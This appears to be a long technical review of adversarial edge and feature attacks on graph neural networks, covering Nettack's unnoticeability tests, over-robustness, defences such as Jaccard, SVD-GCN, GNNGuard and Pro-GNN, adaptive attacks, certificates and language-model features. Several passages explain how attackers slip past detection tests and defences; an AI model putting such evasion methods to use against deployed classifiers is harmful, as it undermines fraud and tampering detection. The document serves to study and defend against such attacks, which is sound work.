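An indirect attack on edges can succeed almost as often as a direct one if it is allowed many changes and the target has few links. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 20 changes on Citeseer, where the average paper has fewer than three links. Their indirect attack succeeded 97% of the time and their direct attack 99%, averaged over the GCN and five other methods. The indirect attack needed to change 7.9 edges on average, compared with 5.9 for the direct attack.

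The indirect attack falls well short of the direct attack when the target has many links. When Chen and colleagues attacked the 40 nodes with the most links in each network, the indirect attack's success rate against the GCN was 66% on Citeseer, 55% on Cora and 5% on PolBlogs. The direct attack succeeded on 100%, 87% and 45% of the same nodes.

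## Does a direct attack stay unnoticeable and leave the node's true class intact?

An altered image counts as an adversarial example only if a person would still see the same thing in it. This standard is hard to apply to graphs because nobody can look at a network of thousands of papers and see that a few citations are false. Direct attacks are a particular concern because they concentrate all their changes on one node, which might make the changes stand out or alter the target so much that the model's new answer is correct. Nettack uses two tests to keep its changes unnoticeable, but it doesn't test whether the target still belongs to its original class.

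### The degree-distribution test

In many real networks, the number of links a node has, called its degree, roughly follows a power law, so most nodes have few links and a few have very many. Zügner and colleagues argued that two graphs are easy to tell apart when their degree distributions differ. Nettack therefore adds or removes a link only if the degrees in the altered graph could plausibly come from the same power law as those in the original.

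The test uses the n nodes that have at least d_min links:

1. Estimate α, which describes how quickly large degrees become rare: α ≈ 1 + n / Σ ln(dᵢ / (d_min − ½)).
2. Compute the log-likelihood of the degrees: l = n ln α + n α ln d_min − (α + 1) Σ ln dᵢ.
3. Do this for the original graph, for the altered graph, and for both lists of degrees combined.
4. Compute Λ = 2 × [l(original) + l(altered) − l(combined)], and accept the change if Λ is below 0.004.

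If the two graphs have exactly the same degrees, Λ is zero.

The plus sign before (α + 1) in the 2018 paper should be a minus sign, because large degrees are rare under a power law and should lower the likelihood. Zügner and colleagues list the correction on the paper's web page and date the fix in their code to December 2021.

The threshold of 0.004 is less strict than it looks, because the altered graph shares nearly all its edges with the original, so Λ starts out close to zero. For two independent samples from the same power law, Λ would exceed 0.004 in 95% of cases. A conventional test would call two distributions different only if Λ exceeded 3.84, which happens by chance 5% of the time. Zügner and colleagues chose the lower value because someone checking for tampering would rather raise many false alarms than miss a real case.

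Suppose an example graph has 1,500 nodes with at least two links, d_min is 2, and the average of ln d over these nodes is 1.25. The target and all its new neighbours start with three links each. Adding four edges to the target gives Λ = 0.0027, which passes the test, while adding six gives 0.0055, which fails. With the misprinted plus sign, adding four edges would give 0.0063 and also fail. If the 2018 experiments ran with this error, the test was probably stricter than intended, so the error would not explain why the attack succeeded.

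The test gets weaker as the graph grows. With ten times as many nodes, the six edges that failed would give only 0.00055.

An attacker can also avoid the test by both deleting and adding edges. Suppose the target has two edges, which gives the attacker a budget of four changes, and both its neighbours have three edges. The attacker deletes the target's edges and connects it to two other nodes that have two edges each. The old neighbours now have two edges, the new ones have three, and the target still has two. The list of degrees is unchanged, so Λ is exactly zero, even though all the target's neighbours have been replaced.

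### The word co-occurrence test

For words, Zügner and colleagues test whether a new word fits the words already in the paper. They decided against comparing how often each word occurs, because if two words that had never appeared together did so in one paper, the counts would hardly change, but a reader might notice. Deleting a word is always allowed, since it creates no new combination.

Let S be the set of words originally in the paper. The attacker may add word i if

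p(i) = (1/|S|) × Σ E(i,j)/d(j) > σ,

where the sum runs over the words j in S. E(i,j) is 1 if words i and j occur together in at least one paper and 0 otherwise, and d(j) is the number of different words that occur together with j. The formula describes a random walk of one step: pick one of the paper's words at random, then pick at random one of the words that occur with it. The result p(i) is the probability of ending at word i. The threshold σ is half the highest value p(i) could have, which a word reaches if it has occurred with every word in S.

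Suppose a paper contains only a specialised word that occurs with 100 others and a common word that occurs with 1,000. The highest possible score is (1/100 + 1/1000)/2 = 0.0055, and σ is half of that, 0.00275. A candidate that has occurred only with the specialised word scores 0.005 and passes, while one that has occurred only with the common word scores 0.0005 and fails. This is sensible because nearly every word occurs with common words. But E(i,j) records only whether two words have occurred together, not how often, so one shared paper has as much effect as a hundred.

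### What the tests change

Zügner and colleagues ran the attack with and without the tests. When they left the tests out, the degree distribution drifted further from the original as the attack made more changes. The attack on the surrogate still succeeded with the tests in place.

For three classes of Cora papers, the researchers listed the ten words that the attack changed most often, both with and without the test. These words made up about half of all word changes. Without the test, the attack often used "david" in papers on neural networks, although no other paper in that class contained the word. In papers on probabilistic models, it used "chemical" and "robots", which were also absent from the rest of the class. With the test on, these words dropped out of the lists, and the neural-network list included "probability", "bayesian" and "inference", each of which occurred more than 25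 times in that class.

The test does not remove every rare word: "acquisition" occurred once among the theory papers and still made the restricted list. Adding plausible words such as "bayesian" and "inference" to a neural-network paper looks less suspicious than adding "david", but it also makes the paper look more like a real paper on probabilistic models.

### Unnoticeable to whom?

Both tests compare the altered graph with the original, which a defender may not have. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021) criticizes earlier attacks in general for this. People can judge whether an image looks natural without seeing the original, but a graph's owner has to look for signs of tampering in the altered version alone. The paper recommends defining "unnoticeable" from the defender's side, though it says no absolute definition exists.

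Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, tested how easily an attacker can evade four such measures, including Nettack's degree test. They used a gradient attack on the whole of Cora. Their attacker generated four times as many candidate edges as it needed, then added the ones that changed the measure least. This cut the noticeability scores by 64% to 100% and reduced the attack's effect on accuracy by at most two percentage points. When the attacker evaded the degree test, the effect on accuracy grew.

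The scores also stayed near zero until the attacker had added edges equal to between 5% and 12% of the graph's original number. On Cora, 5% is about 264 edges, while six edges around a single target are about 0.1%. Jo and colleagues used the conventional 5% significance level. Nettack's threshold is much lower, so a handful of edge changes can exceed it in a small graph, but an attacker who balances additions and deletions still stays below it.

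As a replacement, Jo and colleagues proposed HideNSeek, which trains a model on the attacked graph to estimate how likely each edge is to be genuine. The training leaves out the most suspicious existing edges, treats the rest as genuine, and treats random unlinked pairs as false. The noticeability score is the probability that a genuine edge gets a higher rating than an attack edge, so 0.5 means the model separates them no better than chance. When the gradient attack added 10% more edges, the score was 0.87 on Cora and 0.93 on Citeseer.

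A measure like this is harder for an attacker to evade than a degree test, but it doesn't make a small attack obvious. A score of 0.87 on Cora means that more than 600 genuine edges look more suspicious than a typical false one. Checking a node that the defender already suspects is much easier, since most papers have only a few edges. Jo and colleagues did not test attacks on single nodes, so it is unclear how well the scorer would find Nettack's edges.

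### When the "wrong" answer is right

Even an undetectable change may not be a fair test of a model. With a budget of the target's degree plus two, an attacker can remove all the target's original neighbours or add enough new ones to outnumber them. If a node's neighbours are evidence of its class, a good classifier should change its prediction once enough of them have changed.

To find that point, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, needed graphs for which they knew the best possible classifier. (One of them, Günnemann, is also an author of Nettack.) They generated the graphs artificially with a contextual stochastic block model, which adds nodes one at a time:

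1. Toss a fair coin to choose between two classes.
2. Draw 21 features from a bell curve around the average for that class. The two averages are K standard deviations apart, so a larger K makes the features more informative.
3. Link the node to each earlier node with probability 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't.

Each graph had 1,000 nodes. Each node had an average of about 3.9 links, 3.2 of them to nodes of the same class, which closely matches the averages in Cora. The researchers then added test nodes by the same procedure and attacked them directly by changing edges.

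Since the procedure is known, Gosch and colleagues could calculate a node's most probable class, given its features, its links and the classes of all other nodes. The classifier that always predicts this class is called the Bayes classifier, and no other classifier makes fewer errors on average. If an attack changes the Bayes classifier's prediction, they say that the node's semantic content has changed.

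The log-odds of a class is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other class's. Each link to a node of the target's own class raises the log-odds of that class by about 1.44, and each link to a node of the other class lowers it by the same amount. With K = 1, the features add 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.

Suppose a target has four neighbours, all of its own class, and an attacker with a budget of six links connects it to six nodes of the other class. The target now has two more neighbours from the other class than from its own. The links contribute −2.88, which the features can outweigh for only about 1% of such nodes. The Bayes classifier changes its prediction for nearly all the others.

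The experiment gave almost the same result. With K = 1 and a budget of degree plus two, Gosch and colleagues found a permitted set of changes that altered the most likely class for 99.4% of the targets. They found these sets by linking each target to nodes of the other class with similar features. This only proves that such changes exist within the budget, so they also checked the changes that Nettack itself chose:

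| Budget (K = 1) | Some permitted change alters the class | Nettack's own changes alter the class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 edge | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 edges | 25.7% | 24.8% |
| 3 edges | 46.8% | 43.6% |
| 4 edges | 66.6% | 61.2% |
| Degree of the target | 55.4% | 50.0% |
| Degree plus 2 | 99.4% | 90.1% |

The last column comes from running Nettack against a model that ignores edges. The attack could never succeed, so it always used its full budget. The original algorithm also uses its full budget, even when it succeeds early, so the 90.1% is relevant to the 2018 experiments. If the citation networks behaved like these artificial graphs, even an ideal classifier would have changed its prediction for most of the altered graphs in those experiments.

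### Over-robustness

Fewer than nine in ten of Nettack's successes may be spurious, because an attack can cause a misclassification before it changes the node's most likely class. For example, the victim model may misclassify the node after two changes to the graph, while the most likely class changes only after the fourth. The first two changes have then already shown a real weakness in the model, which the later changes make harder to see.

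Gosch and colleagues therefore separated two kinds of error. In both, the model and the Bayes classifier agree before the attack.

- An altered graph is adversarial if the model changes its answer and the Bayes classifier does not.
- It is an over-robust example if the Bayes classifier changes its answer and the model does not.

They measured robustness by counting how many changes the model withstood before its prediction changed or the budget ran out, dividing this by the target's degree, and averaging over the targets. Over-robustness is the share of this robustness that came after the most likely class had changed. If a model withstands four changes to a node but the most likely class stays the same for only the first two, half of its robustness there is over-robustness.

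With a budget equal to the target's degree, the shares were:

| Model | Attack | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Links to similar nodes of the other class | 30.3% | 25.7% | 14.1% |
| GCN | Nettack | 11.4% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Model that ignores edges | Nettack | 26.4% | 28.4% | 19.2% |

Nettack preserves the node's true class quite well. Against a GCN with K = 1, 94% of the robustness measured with Nettack came before the true class changed. A weaker attack measures robustness less reliably, because the model withstands so many changes that the node's most likely class often changes before the model's prediction does.

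The last row shows that a perfect robustness score can be misleading. An edge attack can't change the predictions of a model that ignores edges, but more than a quarter of that model's measured robustness at K = 1 comes from keeping a prediction after it has become the less likely one. A defence that stopped Nettack completely at this budget would have the same flaw.

Gosch and colleagues reduced over-robustness by combining a GCN with label propagation, which spreads the known classes along the edges. With K = 0.5 and the weaker attack, the GCN's over-robustness fell from 30.3% to 20.9%, while its accuracy rose from 71.5% to 86.1%.

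Nettack's degree test did not help. The researchers had to switch it off for the graphs described so far, whose degrees do not follow a power law. On other generated graphs whose degrees do, they measured almost the same over-robustness with and without the test. They also showed why preserving degrees doesn't preserve classes in general. If one edge joins two nodes of one class and another joins two nodes of the other class, their ends can be swapped so that both edges join different classes, and all four nodes keep their degrees. Repeating this often enough turns a graph with homophily into one with heterophily.

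Nobody knows the Bayes classifier for real graphs, so the evidence there is indirect. In Cora-ML, Gosch and colleagues linked each paper to similar papers from one other class until a GCN's prediction for it changed. For the median paper with a single link, the prediction stayed the same after more than ten added links when they chose the most resistant class. In their artificial graphs, a node's most likely class usually changed within as many edits as the node had links, unless its features alone nearly determined the class. They suspect that the Cora-ML predictions that were hardest to change are over-robust, but can't prove it.

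### Does a false link change what a node is?

A defender of the 2018 experiments can object to the phrase "true class". In the artificial graphs, the coin toss determines a node's class before the node has any links, so no attack can change it. The attack changes the evidence, and the Bayes classifier predicts the class that the altered evidence favors. Real classes often don't depend on edges either, just as adding six false citations to a paper about neural networks doesn't change its topic.

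How much this matters depends on what the attack is meant to demonstrate. If a fraudulent account buys links to honest customers and the model then classifies it as honest, the fraudster has succeeded, even if every possible classifier would have made the same mistake. The model's owner should worry about that, but it provides little evidence about whether a GCN is more fragile than it needs to be, which is what robustness experiments are usually meant to measure.

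In other cases, the node's true class changes. Gosch and colleagues mention an attacker who takes over an innocent social media account and tries to stay undetected. The account's new links are then the best sign that it is no longer innocent, but an over-robust model would still classify it as innocent.

Features are another reason for caution about the 99.4%. The more the features reveal, the less an attacker can change by editing edges:

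| K | Accuracy of the best classifier using features alone | Class changes possible with degree plus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.4% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 51.7% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 24.8% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 9.1% |

Real citation networks probably fall at different points on this scale. In Kipf and Welling's experiments, links improved accuracy much more on Cora than on Pubmed, so the objection should apply more strongly to Cora. The comparison is rough because Cora has seven classes and the artificial graphs have two. Jo and colleagues point out that this kind of analysis is difficult to extend to real graphs.

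### Smaller budgets

The simplest remedy is to allow fewer changes. In the artificial graphs with K = 1, a single edge altered the most likely class for only 9.1% of targets. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, one edge chosen by Nettack made a fixed GCN misclassify 29.6% of targets on Cora and 28.1% on Citeseer. A GCN retrained on the altered graph misclassified 33.5% and 36.4%, respectively.

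If Cora resembles the artificial graphs, most of these successes are real errors of the model. The comparison isn't exact, because the benchmark deliberately included targets with narrow margins and targets with few links, whose true class is probably also easier to change. With a budget of one edge, about two thirds of the targets kept their correct classification, whereas the attacks in the 2018 experiments succeeded on nearly all targets.

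It is harder to judge whether an attack is unnoticeable when its budget grows with the target's degree. Nettack's budget is the target's degree plus two changes. Without the extra two, the share of targets whose predicted class it altered fell from 90.1% to 50.0%. Two changes make a large difference because most nodes in these graphs have between two and five links, but they would hardly matter for a node with 100.

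Nettack's rule still allows few changes compared with the budgets of global attacks. A typical global budget of 5% of all edges allows 263 changes on Cora, and the attacker can concentrate many of them on the same few nodes. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, called such budgets "overly permissive and unrealistic". They introduced a global attack, LR-BCD, that also limits how many edges may change at each node.

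Another approach is to base the budget on what an attacker could really do. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) points out that a real adversary may not be able to rewrite arbitrary edges, so robustness matters more in some applications than in others. But a worst-case test, the kind Zügner and colleagues had in mind, is still useful to a model owner who can't predict what attackers will be able to do, as long as the owner doesn't treat every changed prediction as the model's mistake.

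Large budgets also do less harm when the purpose is to compare models. Gosch and colleagues ranked their models by ordinary robustness and again after discounting changes that altered the class. With Nettack, the two rankings differed only for models that were already close. The rankings differed greatly with an attack that added random links to the other class. Label propagation looked by far the least robust, but when the features were weak (K of 0.5 or less), it was the most robust once the researchers accounted for the changed classes.

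## Do defences stop direct attacks?

Several defences work well against Nettack but much less well against direct attacks in general. They rely on properties that the edges Nettack chooses tend to share, and an attacker who knows which property a defence uses can usually choose edges that lack it.

### Which edges Nettack chooses

*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), the journal version of the Nettack paper, searched for patterns in the changes that the attack makes. Günnemann, in *Graph Neural Networks*, a textbook, summarises what it found when Nettack could only add or delete edges at the target. Compared with nodes in the graph as a whole:

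- the nodes that Nettack linked to the target had few links themselves;
- they lay on the periphery, with few other nodes within two steps and long paths to the rest of the graph;
- their features had little in common with the target's;
- the nodes that Nettack cut off from the target had many links.

Nettack prefers new neighbours with few links because its surrogate model gives a node less weight the more links it has. In *DeepInsight*, Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2021) derived the same preference from the formula for Â². They also predicted that Nettack would increase the number of neighbours the target shares with other nodes, since each shared neighbour adds a two-step route between them.

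The deletions are harder to explain. In the three-neighbour graph used earlier, cutting the target's link to a neighbour with three links raises the surrogate loss by 0.097. If the neighbour has 20 links, the loss rises by only 0.055, so an attacker using this formula seems better off cutting off neighbours with few links. Part of the pattern may come from comparing the deleted neighbours with the whole graph. A node with 20 links is a neighbour of 20 others, so well-connected nodes are more common among a target's neighbours than in the whole graph. Even an attacker who deleted the target's links at random would mostly cut off well-connected nodes.

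The new neighbours also tend to belong to other classes, as Wu and colleagues observed for several attacks in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2022) found that the strongest attacks on every model they tested added more edges than they deleted, although deletions mattered more in attacks on single nodes than in global ones.

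A later paper, *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024), seems to contradict the second item on the list. It reports that attack edges score higher than original edges on several measures of centrality, including closeness. However, the analysis covers a global attack and random changes as well as Nettack, and it averages over edges, so the target itself affects the scores too. A false edge can also be central even when the nodes it connects are not, because if it joins two distant parts of a citation network, many of the shortest paths between them will run through it.

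Patterns like these make detection possible, but not easy. Zhu and colleagues trained a classifier to tell attacked nodes from untouched ones. Using a single structural property, it was correct more than 75% of the time for Nettack, about 90% for Zügner and Günnemann's global attack, and up to 98% for a simple gradient attack. Suppose 1% of Citeseer's 2,110 papers are targets, and the detector correctly classifies 75% of the targets and 75% of the other papers. It would flag about 16 of the 21 targets, along with about 520 untouched papers.

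The journal paper also used the patterns to create attacks. A model learned to use properties such as degree and similarity to predict how much damage an edge would do, and then chose edges in graphs it had not seen. These attacks often worked, though not as well as Nettack. The patterns therefore help identify damaging edges, but Günnemann warned against building defences on them, because the studies had looked only at Nettack and other attacks might produce quite different patterns.

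### Four defences and the patterns they use

The simplest defence deletes edges between dissimilar nodes. Wu and colleagues proposed it in 2019, and Miller and colleagues tested it as the Jaccard model. The Jaccard similarity of two papers is the number of words they share divided by the number of words that occur in either. The owner computes it for every edge, deletes the edges at or below a threshold, and trains an ordinary GCN on what remains. Two papers with 19 words each and one word in common have a similarity of 1/37, or 0.027, so a threshold of zero keeps the edge between them.

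Entezari and colleagues (2020) used the structure of the graph instead. An adjacency matrix is a sum of patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. A large group of nodes with similar neighbours produces a strong pattern, while a single link between unrelated nodes contributes mostly to weak ones. Their defence, SVD-GCN, keeps only the r strongest patterns. Nettack's changes mainly affect the weak patterns, so the defence removes most of their effect.

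GNNGuard, by Zhang and Zitnik (2020), repeats its check before each layer of the network. In the version its developers released as code, it works as follows:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the current representations of every pair of linked nodes.
2. Remove the edges whose similarity is below 0.1.
3. Divide each remaining similarity by the sum for that node, so that each neighbour gets a share.
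4. Give the node a link to itself, and take the exponential of every share.
5. Average the result with the weights from the previous layer.

In the first layer, the cosine similarity of two 19-word papers is the number of shared words divided by 19, so an edge is kept only if the papers share at least two words. The later steps only slightly weaken a false edge that passes this test. Suppose a target has three genuine neighbours with similarity 0.3 and a false one with 0.2. Dividing each similarity by the total gives 0.27 for each genuine neighbour and 0.18 for the false one. The exponentials of these shares are 1.31 and 1.20, so the false neighbour has 91% of the weight of a genuine one.

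Pro-GNN, by Jin and colleagues (2020), learns a new adjacency matrix S while it trains the GCN. S starts as a copy of A, and the training then minimises

L + β₁ ‖S − A‖² + (β₂/2) Σ S(i,j) · ‖xᵢ/√dᵢ − xⱼ/√dⱼ‖²,

where L is the usual training loss, xᵢ holds the features of node i, and β₁ and β₂ set how much each term counts. The second term keeps S close to the observed graph, and the third penalises strong links between nodes with different features. After each step the program also shrinks all singular values by a fixed amount, which removes the weakest patterns, and then does the same to all entries of S, which removes the weakest links. Pro-GNN thus combines the ideas behind the Jaccard and SVD defences, and lets the training data influence which edges go.

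Such defences help against ordinary Nettack. In Miller and colleagues' experiments on Citeseer and Cora, Nettack's direct attacks succeeded less often against the SVD and Jaccard defences than against a GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that many defences withstood Nettack when the attacker ignored the defence.

### Why Nettack was too easy a test

In nearly all early evaluations, researchers ran an attack such as Nettack against an undefended GCN and then tested the defended model on the altered graph. This tests whether a defence resists changes designed for another model, but not how many changes an attacker would need if they designed them for the defended model.

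The difference can be large. In the three-neighbour graph, a direct attacker needs five new edges when the new neighbours, and the nodes behind them, have a score of +1. Now suppose a filter deletes every edge to such nodes but does not otherwise change the model. If the attacker doesn't know about the filter, it deletes all five edges and the attack fails. An attacker who does know looks for new neighbours similar enough to the target to get through. If these nodes are slightly less harmful, with scores of +0.8, six edges are enough. With scores of +0.6, the attacker needs eight. The filter therefore forces an informed attacker to add only one to three extra edges, yet the usual test would show complete protection.

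The attacker needs only a handful of suitable nodes from a harmful class, and these are not hard to find. Even if the words in Cora were spread evenly over the papers, a typical paper would share at least one word with more than a fifth of the others, or about 600 papers. The true number is probably higher, because common words appear in many papers.

### Attacks designed for each defence

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. To find out how much difference this makes, Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by how they worked and chose seven, most of them highly cited, before running any experiments. They included the four above and RGCN, which represents nodes by probability distributions. The other two were:

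- GRAND, which trains on many copies of the graph with random features removed and rewards the model for giving all copies the same answer;
- Soft-Median-GDC, which gives less weight to neighbours whose representations are far from the median.

The single-target experiments used Cora-ML and Citeseer, each with five random splits into training and test nodes. Each split had 120 targets, 20 from each of six groups that ranged from nodes with one link to nodes with 15 to 25. The attack budget went up to twice the target's number of links. The non-adaptive attack was always Nettack, run on an undefended GCN.

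The adaptive attackers knew everything about the victim model, including its weights. They tried Nettack, the gradient attack FGA, PGD and a greedy brute-force search. PGD gives every possible edge change a probability, adjusts all the probabilities together by following the gradient, and then samples changes from them. The brute-force search is slower but simpler. In each round, it tries every single edge change at the target or one of its neighbours, runs the defended model on each altered graph, and keeps the change that does the most damage. For a target with three links in Cora-ML, this takes about 10,000 model runs per round.

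The brute-force search may also change the neighbours' edges, so these attacks are not strictly direct. Chen and colleagues' comparison suggests that this extra freedom helps only a little, but some of the reported damage may come from indirect changes.

Adapting to Jaccard took about half an hour, because the attacker only has to ignore the edges that the filter would delete. SVD-GCN took three days for a first working attack. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed a way to predict how much of a new edge would survive the approximation. Let P be the table that projects onto the r patterns the defence keeps. Its diagonal entry P(j,j) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of a change in the direction of node j remains. For an edge between i and j they used the average,

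W(i,j) = [P(i,i) + P(j,j)] / 2.

The diagonal entries of P always add up to r. If r is 50, their average over the 2,485 papers in Cora-ML is only 0.02, so a false edge between two typical papers loses about 98% of its strength. But a few nodes, mostly those with many links, have large entries, and edges to these nodes keep most of their strength.

To adapt Nettack, the researchers added ln W(i,j) to the score of each edge, where W(i,j) is the edge's weight. An edge with a weight of 0.02 loses 3.9 points and one with a weight of 0.5 loses 0.7, so the attack favours edges that the defence will keep.

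Attacking the other defences took more trial and error. GNNGuard's cut-off at 0.1 hides the gradient of every edge below it, so the attackers switched it off while they searched for changes. Against Pro-GNN, the first changes they found worked only if the owner trained the model with the attackers' random seed. They solved this by attacking several copies trained with different seeds, and left out the slow step that shrinks the singular values. They always tested the final changes against the complete defence.

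Robustness here means the share of targets that the model still classifies correctly, averaged over all budgets. A model that classified every target correctly until the budget reached half of each target's links, and misclassified them all after that, would score a quarter of the maximum. For global attacks, the average covered only the budgets at which a GNN still did better than a model that ignores edges.

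Adaptive attacks lowered these scores by 40% on average. This average covers single-target and global attacks, with and without retraining, so it does not measure direct attacks alone. Against single-target attacks, most defences did little or no better than an undefended GCN at any budget, and at the largest budget nearly every target was misclassified whatever the defence. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept some advantage in certain settings, but less than the papers introducing them had reported. The Cora-ML network was also harder to defend than Citeseer.

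SVD-GCN did worst. Its accuracy fell below 24% in a global attack that changed only 2% of the edges in Cora-ML. Its developers had previously tested it against an adaptive attack, but found a much smaller effect.

Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned the undefended GCN for robustness, as they did the defences, which makes the comparison fairer than one with the usual untuned GCN. If anything, the comparison still favours the defences. An attack can only set an upper limit on a model's robustness, and researchers have spent years improving attacks on the GCN, whereas the adaptive attacks on the defences were first attempts.

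The edges in the successful attacks looked different from Nettack's:

| Defence | What the strongest adaptive attacks did |
|---|---|
| Jaccard | Linked nodes with at least some words in common, but no more often of the same class than in attacks on a GCN |
| SVD-GCN | Linked nodes with very many links and central positions |
| GNNGuard | Linked nodes with very similar features, and deleted more edges |
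| Soft-Median-GDC | Linked somewhat similar nodes when attacking a single target, and deleted more edges |

Unlike Nettack, which tends to select poorly connected, peripheral nodes, the attack on SVD-GCN tends to select well-connected, central ones. The Jaccard defence's word-similarity filter is weak because the attackers met its condition and still linked nodes of different classes as freely as before.

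Not every attacker can adapt, however. The adaptive attacks assume an attacker who knows the defence, the weights and the data, but a fraudster may know only a public part of the graph. Even a crude filter might stop most of such an attacker's attempts, as long as the attacker didn't learn about it. Someone who did could get around it with half an hour of work.

Mujkanovic and colleagues published the altered graphs from their attacks for others to test new defences on. A defence that fails on any of these graphs is not robust in the worst case, but passing is only weak evidence of robustness. For example, SVD-GCN would pass part of the test if the graphs made specifically against it were left out. The researchers did not test adversarial training, in which the owner trains the model on attacked graphs, partly because it needs a clean graph to start from. If the attacker has already altered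 the data, the training may reinforce the damage.

### What a certificate guarantees

A robustness certificate proves that none of a stated set of allowed changes will alter a given model's predicted class for a given node. Even the best attack cannot prove this, because it may miss a harmful change.

The usual way to limit the changes is to set both a global budget for the whole graph and a local budget for each node. Local budgets are especially relevant to direct attacks, since every edge that a direct attacker changes counts towards the target's own limit. If c* is the class the model predicts now, the certificate depends on the worst-case margin for every other class c,

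m(c*, c) = min [f(G′, c*) − f(G′, c)],

where f(G′, c) is the target's score for class c on the altered graph G′, and the minimum runs over all allowed graphs. If it is above zero for every c, no allowed change can alter the prediction.

There are usually far too many graphs to check, so most certificates compute a lower bound on the margin instead. One way is to let edges take any strength between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easier but includes graphs that could not exist. A positive bound proves that the node is safe. Günnemann explains that a negative bound is inconclusive, because the true margin may still be positive.

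Some certificates don't cover the changes that matter most in a direct attack. Zügner and Günnemann's 2020 certificate for the GCN covers only deleted edges, but attackers mostly add edges. In the three-neighbour graph, where every node near the target has a score of −1, adding five edges can make the surrogate misclassify the target, but no number of deletions can, because the loss stays a sum of negative terms. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019) did better for models that spread information by a method related to PageRank. If only local budgets apply, they can compute the exact worst case in a reasonable time.

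Another approach, randomised smoothing, works for any model. The owner runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the graph and takes the most common answer as the prediction. Suppose the random noise deletes each edge with probability 0.9 and never adds any, and that without an attack the model gives the target its true class in 99% of copies. If an attacker adds r false edges, the noise deletes all of them with probability 0.9ʳ. Those copies are the same as they would have been without the attack, so the model predicts the true class in at least 0.99 × 0.9ʳ of all copies. For six false edges this bound is 52.6%, which is a majority, so the prediction is certified. For seven it is 47.4%, which is too low to guarantee the prediction.

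The certificate has a serious drawback, because a target with three links loses all of them in 73% of the copies, and the model then has to classify it by its own features. A guarantee against six false links for a node with three genuine ones may also be over-robust, since that many false links could change the evidence about the node's class. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed model with fixed weights, so it does not cover poisoning. The owner can only estimate the 99% by sampling, so the certificate holds with high probability, not certainty.

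### Features from language models

If a target's own features identify its class clearly, its neighbours matter less, so false edges should do less harm. Language models can supply such features because they use the full text of a paper instead of a list of its words. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, tested how much such features help against Nettack and other attacks.

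They combined eight ways of producing features from text with three graph networks, GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE. GraphSAGE keeps a node's own features separate from the average of its neighbours' features. They used Cora, Pubmed, part of an Amazon network of products that customers buy together, and part of Tape-arxiv23, a citation network of computer-science papers from 2023 or later. Tape-arxiv23 is useful because many of the language models were trained too early to have seen its papers.

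The attacker could see the graph, the texts and some of the labels, but did not know the victim model. Each target had more than ten edges, and Nettack changed up to five edges per target before the victim model was trained. The table shows accuracy on the targets at the higher attack level, with the fall relative to accuracy on the clean graph in brackets. "Simple" means traditional word-based features. TAPE prompts GPT-3.5 to suggest a class for each text and explain why, then trains a smaller language model on the text and the explanation.

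| Network | GCN, simple | GCN, TAPE | GraphSAGE, simple | GraphSAGE, TAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 58.2% (32.0%) | 65.4% (21.3%) | 65.5% (20.2%) | 73.0% (11.6%) |
| Pubmed | 70.9% (20.7%) | 84.8% (6.2%) | 81.7% (7.0%) | 90.0% (1.0%) |
| Amazon products | 75.1% (11.3%) | 85.5% (3.4%) | 69.0% (13.3%) | 87.1% (1.3%) |
| Tape-arxiv23 | 56.4% (17.7%) | 67.3% (12.5%) | 61.3% (12.1%) | 77.4% (4.1%) |

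TAPE reduced the damage in every case, and combining TAPE with GraphSAGE nearly eliminated the damage on two of the datasets. The other methods usually helped too. Only four of the 96 combinations of method, graph network and dataset were less accurate under attack than the same graph network with simple features. But part of this advantage comes from higher accuracy before the attack. With GAT on Tape-arxiv23, six of the eight methods lost a larger share of their accuracy than the simple features did.

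The improvement probably comes from language-model features separating the classes better. Ma, Wang and Yan looked at the papers in Pubmed whose features were most similar to a given paper's. With TAPE, 92% of these belonged to the same class as the given paper, compared with 76% for simple features. This kind of gain is more convincing than one from an edge filter because it doesn't depend on the false edges having a particular property.

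Still, the test was mild. It allowed five changes for a target with 11 links, while the 2018 rule would allow 13. The attacks were also not adaptive, the same weakness that made the earlier defences look better than they were. An attacker with a similar language model could search for the new neighbours that do the most harm to a model using the language model's features.

The researchers also used the features to clean the graph. They report that this made the models considerably more robust, and that the models were sometimes more accurate than on the original, unattacked graph. The method is similar to the Jaccard filter but more sophisticated, so the natural next step would be to test it against adaptive attacks.

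Attackers can also exploit a model's reliance on text by changing the text. In a global attack on Pubmed, Ma, Wang and Yan altered edges and paraphrased training texts. The paraphrasing lowered a GCN's accuracy by a further 0.7 percentage points with simple features, and by a further 7.6 points with features from E5-Large, a language model that had been among the most robust against changes to edges alone.
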